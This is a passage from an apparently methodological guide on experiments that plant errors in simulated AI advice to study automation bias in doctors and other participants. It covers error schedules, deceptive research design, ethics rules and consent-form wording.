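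Rotating the errors across the tasks would have separated the effect of the error from the effect of the task. To write each of the three errors into each of the three tasks, the researchers would have needed nine faulty plans instead of three, plus three correct ones. Each participant would still have seen one version of each task, so the sessions would have been no longer. The researchers would have had more plans to write and check, and would have needed more participants to compare so many versions.

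### Physicians and an invented disease

The errors described so far are each visible in a single piece of advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an error that physicians could discover only by watching what happened to a series of patients. The physicians, recruited through the online platform Prolific, imagined treating a fictitious rare illness, Lyndsay syndrome, with a fictitious drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified each of 60 patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug, with 30 in each group. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

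The classification was false in both experiments because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both groups was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was zero.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
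|---|---|---|
| Physicians analysed | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, their rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "less sensitive" patients but too high for the others. In the second, they rated a useless drug as moderately effective in both groups. Two earlier experiments by the same researchers found the same pattern among ordinary internet users.

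No physicians worked without the labels, so we can't tell from these results how much of the overrating came from the AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that people often come to believe in an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the physicians might have overrated the useless drug without the AI. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the AI's influence, because the groups differed only in their label.

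The error was also harder to catch than it looks. In the first experiment, the physicians withheld the drug from an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to estimate reliably how often such patients recovered without it. Physicians could have collected this evidence by withholding the drug more often, but following the AI's labels made them less likely to do so. A pilot without the labels would have helped show how well physicians can judge a drug from 60 outcomes.

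Vinas and colleagues invented Lyndsay syndrome so that physicians' previous experience would not affect their answers. This also has an ethical advantage, because physicians cannot apply a false belief about an invented disease to real patients. But it removes the knowledge that experts normally use to catch errors, such as what a cardiologist knows about heart valves. The physicians had only the recovery counts, and medical training may not make people much better at keeping track of those. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and the researchers think most probably assumed someone had. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how physicians learn from outcomes under a misleading label than about whether they would notice a mistake in their own specialty. To test whether they would notice, researchers can use fictional patients with real diseases and treatments.

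### A worked example

Suppose researchers turn the heart-sound question into a vignette of this kind for final-year medical students (the panel's comments and the pilot figures below are invented). The second heart sound comes from two valves closing, the aortic valve first and the pulmonary valve just after. With an atrial septal defect, extra blood passes through the right side of the heart, so the pulmonary valve closes late and the gap between the two sounds grows.

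The researchers first ask three cardiologists the question. All three choose the atrial septal defect, but one objects that another of the five options, a large pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), can also widen the gap. The researchers delete that option because a student who picked it could claim to be right.

For the wrong advice, they keep GPT-4o Mini's incorrect conclusion, aortic stenosis, but rewrite its explanation by hand. The original explanation refers to "changes in the timing", which is too vague for a student to check, so only someone who already knew the answer could object to it. The new explanation contains one definite mistake, and they write the correct version to match.

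| Correct version | Wrong version |
|---|---|
| The most likely cause is an atrial septal defect. Extra blood passes through the right side of the heart, so the pulmonary valve closes late and the gap between the two sounds widens. | The most likely cause is aortic stenosis. Blood leaves the left side of the heart more slowly than usual, so the aortic valve closes late and the gap between the two sounds widens. |

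Each version has 33 words and the same structure. The explanation in the wrong version is accurate until its final clause. Aortic stenosis makes the aortic valve close late, but since that valve normally closes first, the delay brings the two sounds closer together. A student who remembers which valve normally closes first can work this out without memorising the answer.

The cardiologists rate the error as plausible but only mildly harmful, because a doctor who suspected either condition would order an ultrasound of the heart, which would show the correct diagnosis. The researchers accept this for a study of reasoning, though they will need another case to find out whether students miss dangerous advice.

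They then run the pilot. Of 20 students who see the case with no advice, 12 choose the atrial septal defect and two choose aortic stenosis. Another 20 read the wrong version on paper and look for mistakes, and 13 find the faulty clause. In a run-through of the full task, four of ten students accept the advice. Students can catch the error, but it isn't obvious, and few would have chosen aortic stenosis on their own, so the researchers keep it. Because the disease is real, they also save the correct explanation to give to every student who sees the wrong one.

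## Setting how often and when the advice is wrong

Researchers have to decide how many errors to include and where to put them. Both decisions affect the result because participants learn about the AI during the study. Each mistake they notice makes them more likely to doubt the next suggestion, so the error rate is itself an experimental treatment.

### How noticed mistakes change expectations

Suppose a doctor expects the wrist program to be right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had watched it get nine of ten past cases right. She then reads six X-rays and notices that the program is wrong on three of them. Counting old and new cases together, it has been right on 12 of 16, so she should now expect 75% accuracy:

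(10 × 0.9 + 3) ÷ (10 + 6) = 0.75

The calculation depends on which errors she notices. If she catches only one of the three, she counts five correct results out of six, and her expectation falls only to 87.5%. If she catches none, it rises to about 94%, because she counts all three errors as correct results. Expectations also change less when they rest on more experience. A doctor whose 90% rests on 100 past cases would still expect about 88% after noticing all three errors. Participants will therefore lose confidence faster in a simulated AI they have never seen before than in a tool they have used for years.

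People do not weigh an aid's successes and failures equally. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. The calculation that weighs both equally therefore probably understates how much a noticed mistake lowers expectations.

Researchers also control how many errors participants notice. If they reveal the correct answer after every case, participants can see every error, which is how those in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned to discount the model that was always wrong. A 30% error rate is a much stronger warning with feedback than without it.

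### Ten correct suggestions, then 12 wrong in 40

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard score for describing breast findings and deciding what should happen next. The simulated AI's first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
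|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

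According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The fall in accuracy therefore does not measure the harm done by the wrong suggestions, since some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. The very experienced group's 45.5% accuracy also comes from only 60 decisions, with five people rating 12 mammograms each.

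A BI-RADS score may also be an incomplete measure of reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees chose both a BI-RADS category and a management plan. When the AI's estimate was wrong, there was a statistically significant fall in correct plans but not in correct categories. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had chosen the right category, they still changed the plan to follow the AI.

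The schedule is also unlike practice, both because of the high error rate that Sánchez criticises and because the opening run of correct advice does not fit with what came after it. A tool that errs on 30% of cases will get its first ten right only about 3% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for a tool that errs on 4%. The radiologists used a program that performed well at first and then abruptly became poor, which is an unusual way for a real system to fail.

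These two departures from practice probably have opposite effects. The run of correct suggestions would encourage radiologists to follow the AI, while the frequent errors would discourage them. The overall averages cannot show which effect was larger, but comparing responses to the first few wrong suggestions with responses to the last few would give some idea.

The same schedule was probably also a different treatment for each group. As a rough illustration, assume that a radiologist who rated a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion had noticed the error. The very experienced readers then noticed between five and six of the 12 errors, and the inexperienced readers between two and three. If both groups had started with the doctor's 90% expectation, weighted as ten cases, the very experienced readers would have finished the session expecting the AI to be right about 89% of the time.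 The inexperienced readers, whom the AI misled most often, would have raised their estimate to about 94%. The AI's true accuracy over the session was 76%.

Reading times also fell during the session, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists may have been checking less, or they may only have been getting used to the software.

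### Errors that nobody can overlook

The radiologists had to find the errors themselves, but in the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues showed participants when the tool failed. The 577 participants predicted whether the tool would succeed at each of the ten diagrams and earned ten cents for every correct prediction. They saw each result and then a summary that included the tool's error rate, which was 10%, 30% or 50%.

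Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid fell only from 27 cents at the lowest error rate to 21 at the highest. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents at the three error rates, a drop of 20 cents rather than six. They may have given more weight to what they already believed about AI than to ten demonstrations. They also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so even those who trusted the tool might have doubted their ability to use it.

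Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things is difficult to predict. Consistent with this, people in two earlier studies judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy. In their experiment, the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

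Easy errors may still have affected what people believed. On a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be worsened significantly more after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

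It may still matter which cases carry the errors. Anthis and colleagues presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so the errors were clustered at one end of the sequence. They also revealed every error, so difficulty could not have its most obvious effect, which is that people are more likely to spot a mistake on an easy case.

### The first failure

The first error a participant notices differs from all later ones because its surprise cannot be repeated. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured how much difference this makes. They had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening displays of tank levels, flow rates and past readings. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults without the aid and had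 passed a test. The researchers had also warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

Every student received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had already received one at the start, and the other half had seen only correct diagnoses until then.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
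|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One earlier failure cut the acceptance rate by more than three quarters. Of the 11 students who followed the final diagnosis, five had opened every display needed to tell that it was wrong, so the surprise error also misled students who were still checking.

The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on how much the opening ten suggestions contributed to the mammography result. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, describes another experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. But every student in the spacecraft experiment saw at least five correct diagnoses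 just before the final failure, so the experiment did not test what happens without such a run. With 22 students in each group, Reichenbach and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect.

Averaging over many errors in a study can hide the first-failure effect. Suppose a participant has a 20.4% chance of following the first wrong suggestion and a 4.5% chance of following each of the next 11. The average over all 12 is 5.8%, a poor estimate of how likely that person is to follow a reliable tool the first time it fails. Researchers should at least report the first error separately. They also need to vary which case contains it, since otherwise a high acceptance rate might only reflect the difficulty of that case.

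A study that measures only the first failure needs many participants, because each one supplies a single useful decision. Even with 44 students, the 95% confidence interval for the 20.4% figure is roughly 11% to 35%. Researchers also have to keep participants from guessing when the failure will come. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student to expect five half-hour blocks, then ended the session after one block or four, as soon as the student had responded to the final diagnosis.

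An early error can make people wary of later advice. Students who saw one at the start of the longer session rated the aid as much less trustworthy. Their trust ratings were still lower half an hour and five correct diagnoses later, and recovered only slowly over the following hour. They also opened 97.4% of the information needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it fail. Researchers writing for Dalhousie University describe a more extreme case, in which an automated system improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Trust kept falling throughout, even after the system stopped making mistakes. Researchers who put errors early are therefore studying people who are already wary. To see whether that wariness fades, they can use the schedule that Rieger, Kugler and colleagues chose for a simulated X-ray task, in which the same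 participants received perfect support, then imperfect, then perfect again.

### Constant reliability and rare targets

Participants may also respond to how steady the error rate is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

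The effect depended on participants having other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. A researcher who gives participants one task for ten minutes may find them vigilant at any error rate and wrongly conclude that a low rate does no harm.

Research on visual search gives another reason to worry about low error rates. People searching a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in luggage scans, miss it more often when targets are rare. They seem to learn that there is usually nothing to find, so they give up sooner or need more evidence before reporting a target.

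In a study of AI advice, both the AI's mistakes and the condition people are looking for can be rare. A doctor who knows that a third of the wrists are broken will probably search harder for a fracture in an image the AI left unmarked than a doctor who expects one in twenty to be broken. If a study includes many fractures and many AI errors, doctors will probably catch more of the fractures the AI misses than they would at work.

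Keeping fractures rare limits how many omissions researchers can plant. If one wrist in 20 is broken, a set of 40 images contains two fractures, so the program can miss at most two. To plant 12 missed fractures, researchers would need at least 240 images, even if the program missed every fracture. They can shorten the session by including a higher proportion of fractures, but they should then report that higher rate alongside the number of omissions people caught.

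### Tying the advice to the participant's own answer

Some researchers fix how often the AI agrees with the participant instead of how often it is right. Van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, a Wizard of Oz study, in which people secretly control what participants think is a machine. Participants had up to two seconds to decide whether a face was a real photograph or computer-generated. They then saw the supposed AI's answer, which matched their own on a random 75% of trials. Each of the 34 participants judged 560 faces in 20 blocks of 28, and rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100 after each block.

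With this design, the researchers do not set the AI's error rate. On a question with two possible answers, the AI is right when it agrees with a correct answer or disagrees with a wrong one. For a participant who is right on a share *a* of trials, the AI's accuracy is therefore:

0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.5*a*

The AI is right 55% of the time for someone who judges 60% of the faces correctly, and 70% of the time for someone who judges 90% correctly. It agrees with both people equally often, and its accuracy cannot exceed 75% for either.

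This is useful for studying how people judge an AI that disagrees with them, because skilled and unskilled participants see the same amount of disagreement on average. The AI should agree on 21 faces in a block of 28, but the number will often fall anywhere from 19 to 23 by chance. Van der Meer and colleagues used this variation, and modelled each participant's rating from the agreements and disagreements that person had seen.

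The design is less suitable for measuring over-reliance. When the AI disagrees with a participant, it may be correcting them or making a mistake, depending on whether the participant was right. Participants in this study also rated the AI without revising their answers. Researchers could adapt the design by taking each participant's answer first, then giving wrong advice on a fixed share of the cases that the person got right. Anyone who switched to the wrong answer would have done better without the advice, which satisfies the narrow definition of over-reliance. The researchers would have to prepare wrong advice for every case, and weaker participants would receive fewer errors because they get fewer cases right.

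### Choosing a schedule

Including more errors makes the comparison between responses to correct and wrong advice more precise, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If a participant judges 40 cases and responses to both kinds of advice are equally variable, raising the number of wrong suggestions from four to 12 reduces the standard error of the difference by about 35%. Going from 12 to 20 reduces it by only another 8%.

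A balanced schedule, in which the advice is wrong half the time, is rarely worth using. On a yes-or-no question, such advice is no better than a coin toss, and a participant who works this out has good reason to ignore it. A balanced schedule makes most sense in a short study without feedback, where participants have little chance to learn the error rate.

Whichever schedule they choose, researchers should vary the position of the errors between participants and record where each one appeared. They can then check whether people became more careful as the study went on.

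| Schedule | Example with 40 cases | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single late error | One wrong suggestion, at a random place in the last ten | How many people follow the first failure of a tool that has seemed reliable? | One useful decision per person |
| Low constant rate | Four wrong suggestions, scattered at random | How well do people catch occasional errors while they are busy with other work? | Few errors per person, and a long session if complacency is to develop |
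| Balanced half | 20 wrong suggestions, scattered at random | How differently do people respond to correct and wrong advice? | People may learn to ignore the AI |
| Early and late error | One wrong suggestion among the first five and one among the last five | Does an early failure still protect people later on? | Needs a second group with no early error |
| Correct, faulty, correct | No errors in the first and last ten, six in the middle 20 | Does reliance recover once the errors stop? | Practice and tiredness also change over the session |
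| Fixed agreement | The AI matches the participant's own answer on 30 cases | How do people judge an AI that often disagrees with them? | The error rate depends on the participant's skill |

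## What participants are told, and what the rules allow

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice have to hide something from participants, because pointing out the errors beforehand would prevent the study from measuring whether people catch them. They can choose how much to hide, and that choice affects both whether the study is ethical and how carefully participants check the advice.

### What counts as deception

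Suppose researchers recruiting doctors for the wrist study tell them that they will read X-rays with the help of software. The researchers withhold the study's purpose, which is to learn how doctors respond to the software's mistakes. They also don't disclose that they planted errors in three of the ten suggestions. Finally, they say the program is 97% accurate, which is a false statement because 30% of the advice in the study is wrong.

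Researchers disagree about which of these acts are deception. Experimental economists usually reserve the word for false statements. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a guide to research ethics in psychology, likewise counts misinforming people as deception, but not concealing information from them. The condition for deceptive studies in US regulations is broader, covering people who are "unaware of or misled" about the nature or purposes of the research. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* accordingly applies the same condition to incomplete disclosure as to deception, so withholding a study's purpose can bring it under the deception rules there.

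Silence about planted errors is the hardest of the three to classify. A doctor who sees a box around a bone will assume that the program drew it. The researchers never told her so, but they know she will assume it, and the study depends on that. They can truthfully warn her that the program makes mistakes, but she will think of the program's own mistakes, not ones that somebody added. She may see little difference between this silence and a lie. It is safer to treat the silence as deception whenever participants would reasonably assume that nobody had tampered with the advice.

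A study may also deceive only some of its participants. The comparison doctors in the wrist study see no boxes, so they form no false belief about who drew them. Before applying for approval, researchers should write down what each group will believe about the advice and mark which of those beliefs are false.

### What the rules require

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant scientific, educational or applied value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Researchers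 with good reason can therefore wait until everyone has taken part, so that early participants can't warn later ones. The association is revising the code. *Ethics Committee Presents*, from the programme of the association's August 2026 convention, still refers to a "current draft", so researchers should check which version applies.

In the United States, research that federal agencies conduct or support must also follow the Common Rule, set out in *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017). A seeded-error study can comply in two ways.

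One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the procedure must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles while exposed to noise. If a study involves deception, the exemption applies only if participants authorise it by agreeing to take part after being told that they will be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purposes. Campbell University's *A Guidance and Educational Tool for Benign Behavioral Interventions* (2019), which reproduces advice from a federal committee, explains that ethics review would add little protection because the risk is low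 and the agreement respects people's autonomy.

Many online studies of AI advice could qualify for the exemption, though some of the designs in earlier sections might not. The exemption covers information that researchers collect through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording, which may exclude eye-tracking. It also requires that the records don't identify participants, that disclosing them wouldn't harm participants, or that they go through a limited privacy review. This condition matters more for doctors, whose reputations could suffer if their mistakes became known, than for anonymous crowd workers.

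The other way is for researchers to ask an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, for permission to leave out or change standard consent items, such as the explanation of the study's purpose. The board must first find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that the researchers could not practicably do it without the change, and that the change will not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

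There is a limit to what the board can alter. Participants must still receive the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. A researcher can therefore defend hiding which X-rays carry false boxes, since few people would refuse to read X-rays on that account. Hiding the fact that the doctor's employer will see her score would be much harder to defend. (A board can also waive consent altogether under the same conditions, but a study whose participants knowingly sit down to a task seldom needs that.)

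The table sets the three sets of requirements side by side.

| Test | APA standard 8.07 | Common Rule, altered consent | Common Rule, exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Significant scientific, educational or applied value | Benefits and knowledge must justify the risks | No separate test |
| No workable alternative | No effective method without deception is feasible | The study is not practicable without the change | No separate test |
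| Limited risk | No expected physical pain or severe emotional distress | Minimal risk, and no harm to rights or welfare | Brief, harmless, painless and not likely to embarrass |
| Disclosure afterwards | By the end of data collection at the latest | Whenever appropriate | No separate test |
| Agreement to be deceived | Not required | Not required | Required beforehand |

The first two columns share four tests: value, necessity, limited risk and timely disclosure. The exemption replaces most of these with prior agreement, so a researcher could meet its terms without showing that the deception was needed or explaining it afterwards. Psychologists running an exempt study still have to satisfy standard 8.07, and universities can add their own conditions. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for justifying the deception, showing that alternatives are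 inadequate, minimising the risks and debriefing participants.

Researchers outside the United States have to check other standards. Canadian institutions follow a national policy called TCPS 2, and medical researchers in many countries also follow the Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines. Approval under US rules does not show that a study meets any of these.

Seeded-error studies are more likely to fail the necessity test than any other, because researchers tend to apply it to the errors and forget the cover story. Each false statement needs its own justification, and a good reason for planting 12 mistakes may not justify claiming that the program is 97% accurate.

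### The economists' objection

Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants at all, mainly because an experiment works only if people believe the instructions. When researchers deceive someone and then admit it, that person has reason to doubt the next researcher, and may tell friends. The researcher who lied gets a cleaner experiment, but the distrust affects everyone who recruits from the same population. Since no single lie does much damage, each researcher can justify one more, even as trust declines.

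This argument is especially strong for seeded-error studies, because suspicion affects the behaviour they measure. Suppose 60% of unsuspecting participants accept a planted error, compared with 30% of those who suspect a trick. The overall acceptance rate is 57% if one participant in ten is suspicious, but 45% if half are. Two laboratories could run identical studies and get different results because one recruits people who have taken part in many psychology experiments.

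Defenders of deception reply that some questions cannot be studied without it. Researchers can learn little about how people respond to an unexpected failure if they may never conceal a planted one. Defenders also doubt that suspicion spreads as far as economists fear, since participants may see a false cover story as a normal part of a psychology experiment and still take the task seriously. The objection to deception is also mainly to false statements. A researcher who warns participants that the advice may be wrong, without saying when, has told them nothing false, although they may still mind that the mistakes were planted.

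Many researchers ask participants whether they have been deceived before. The answers may help in choosing a sample, but they cannot show how much past deception changes later behaviour. Some participants will not remember, and people who have been in deceptive studies have usually been in more studies of every kind, so they may differ for other reasons. A better test is to deceive a random half of the participants in one experiment, debrief them, and invite everyone to a second experiment with planted errors. The researchers would compare how many people from each half return and how often those who return accept the errors. They need both comparisons because, if the deceived people who minded most stay away, the second alone would make deception look harmless.

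### Two studies with different levels of honesty

Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, asked 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets in a two-storey building to choose one of four coffee machines within 20 seconds. The best machine was the one where they could get coffee soonest, given the walking distance and the queue. Participants saw the machines either on a flat map or through the walls in an "X-ray" view. In half the trials, an AI also recommended a machine.

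In each block of eight trials, the simulated AI recommended the best machine five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. The researchers told participants that its suggestions could be wrong, but didn't say how accurate it was or give feedback after each choice. They always called it "the AI" and avoided making it sound human, so that differences in trust would not obscure the effect of the display.

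The warning did not stop people from following bad suggestions. With the X-ray view, participants accepted an average of 1.41 of the three wrong suggestions in a block, or about 47%. With the map they accepted 0.72, or 24%, roughly the rate expected if they had picked machines at random. Most participants said in interviews that with the map they chose for themselves first and then looked at the AI's suggestion, while with the X-ray view they often started from the suggestion. People given the same warning therefore behaved very differently depending on how easily they could check the advice. Since everyone received the warning, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

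In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) falsely told some participants that an AI system was analysing moral dilemmas independently. In fact, a hidden operator was playing recordings in a synthetic voice. The 165 participants, in Moscow, judged 18 dilemmas in which one person must die to save several. On 12 of these, the recordings gave answers that went against the prevailing moral view. One group heard only the recorded answers before giving their own, and another also heard a short justification. A third group took part in a video call with six actors who gave scripted answers, and a control group answered alone.

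The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that did not, and Venerina and colleagues consider its influence comparable to that of the human majority. (Their description of the measure is inconsistent, because they treat answers close to the control group's as conformity, but the recordings contradicted the control group, so close answers ought to mean independence.) An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers fully explained to participants afterwards that they had simulated the AI. No participants reported having been in a conformity or deception experiment before.

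The two studies differ in the kind of deception as well as the amount. Participants with the headset heard a true statement about errors, but they probably also believed that a working AI was making the suggestions, which the researchers had actually fixed in advance. Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention correcting this belief in the main text of their paper. The Moscow participants heard an outright falsehood and later learned the truth. A study can therefore be honest about whether the advice might be wrong but misleading about where it came from, so researchers have to decide on each separately.

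The Moscow researchers used recordings to control exactly what participants heard and when, but they did not need a fictional AI for that. They could have instructed a language model to argue for the answers they wanted, as Jones and colleagues did, and recorded its output. An AI would then have produced the words, and the only falsehood would have been that it reached its conclusions independently.

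### Five levels of disclosure

Researchers can arrange their options from most to least open. The wording in the table is for the wrist study.

| Level | What the doctor hears | What she does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Exact error rate | "The advice is wrong on three of these ten X-rays." | Which three |
| General warning | "The advice may be wrong." | How often, and that researchers planted the errors |
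| Authorised deception | "Some information in this study may be false until the end." | What is false |
| Silence | Nothing about errors | That any were planted |
| False assurance | "The program is 97% accurate." | That the statement is untrue |

The most open wording in the table does not always produce the most checking. A doctor who hears that the advice is wrong on 1% of X-rays may relax more than one who hears only that it may be wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who knew they had a better AI spent less time on the résumés. And a doctor who knows that exactly three suggestions are wrong can search hard until she has found three and then accept the rest. Researchers can avoid this by stating the error rate for a larger set of cases and drawing each participant's ten from that set.

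An exact accuracy figure also has to mean what participants think it means. The AI in the headset study had an "average accuracy" of 75%, but only because the researchers counted each mediocre suggestion as half correct. It recommended the best machine in five of the eight trials in each block, or 62.5%. A participant who heard "75% accurate" would have expected two wrong suggestions per block instead of three.

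Knowing the rate can also change what it is sensible to do. With the X-ray view and no AI, the median participant in that study scored 0.66 on the same scale. Someone who knew the AI scored 0.75 would have done better by following it every time, errors included, than by working alone. A study that gives the exact rate therefore partly tests whether people can use a number well. Researchers are now also testing accuracy figures as a remedy for automation bias. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that gives physicians a language model's baseline accuracy along with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the same physicians receive both, the trial can't show what the accuracy figure does by itself.

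Warning people that an aid can fail seems to have little effect unless the warning is specific. Students in the experiments by Skitka and by Reichenbach and colleagues still followed wrong advice after such a warning. Of the remedies Skitka tried, only explaining the two kinds of error helped. If people still follow planted errors after an honest warning, a researcher can't easily meet the necessity test by arguing that the study requires silence or a lie.

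In authorised deception, researchers give participants notice about the study, not about the AI, so they can combine it with either silence or a false statement about the AI. The notice may make participants look for the deception. Jones and colleagues gave such notice on their consent form, and the model that was always wrong still persuaded many participants. The notice may have reduced that number, but the researchers had no group without it for comparison.

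When researchers say nothing about errors, participants make their own assumptions. Vinas and colleagues, for example, suspected that the physicians in their study believed the AI had been validated. Saying nothing is realistic if users of the real tool would also have to guess. But if the real tool displays a warning on every screen, as many chatbots do, a study that omits the warning is unrealistic and may exaggerate how often people follow the tool's mistakes.

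Falsely assuring participants that an AI is accurate probably makes them more likely to accept its advice, but the study then measures their response to the assurance as much as their response to the AI. A doctor who follows wrong advice from a program she believes is 97% accurate may be reasoning well from what the researchers told her. Participants may also doubt the cover story, as one radiologist did in the study by Bernstein and colleagues.

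This evidence comes from separate studies with different tasks, so it can't establish how much each step matters. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different wordings of the same study. If half of the people who are told nothing accept a planted error, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group, each judging one error, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% in another group. Recruiting that many radiologists would be expensive, but recruiting that many online participants is feasible.

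Until someone does this, a truthful general warning is the best default. It passes the ethical tests most easily, and enough people still make mistakes after being warned for a study to be informative. Authorised deception is appropriate if participants must believe something false, for example that a simulated AI is real. False claims about accuracy are hard to justify unless the study is about their effect.

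### Wording the consent form

For the exemption, the participant must learn that she "will be unaware of or misled", so a form that only mentions a possibility may not be enough. Researchers often prefer the word "may" because some groups will hear nothing false. They can satisfy both concerns by stating as a certainty what is true of everyone, which is that nobody will know the full purpose until the end. A form for the wrist study might read:

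> This study is about how doctors make decisions with advice from a computer program. You will look at ten X-rays and decide whether each wrist is broken, which takes about 30 minutes. We will not tell you the full purpose of the study until you have finished, and until then some of the information you receive may be incomplete or false. We do this because knowing everything in advance could change how people respond. We have not hidden any risk to you. Your decisions will not affect any patient's care, and we will not share your individual results with your employer. When you finish, we will tell you what was hidden or false and why, and give you the correct answer for each X-ray. You can then ask us to delete your data. You can also stop at any time without giving a reason or losing your payment. By ticking the box below, you agree to take part and confirm you understand that you will not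 know the full purpose until the end and that some information may be false.

The second paragraph is deliberately vague about what may be false. If it referred to "the program's advice", the consent would be better informed, but doctors would check that advice more closely than usual. A review board may reasonably ask for the more specific version, in which case researchers can give each version to half the participants in a pilot and see whether acceptance rates differ. The third paragraph limits what the doctor is agreeing to. Without it, a doctor who accepts that some information may be false couldn't know that the false information doesn't concern her own safety or career. The researchers must be able to keep the promises this paragraph makes.

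If they can do without deception, they can replace the second paragraph with a plain account:

> We prepared the program's advice for this study. Some of it is wrong, and we put some of the mistakes there ourselves. We will tell you which advice was wrong when you have finished.

This version suits studies that compare two kinds of training or two displays, because every group hears the same thing. It is less suitable for estimating how often doctors would miss errors at work, where nobody announces that mistakes have been planted.

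### When the registration gives the study away

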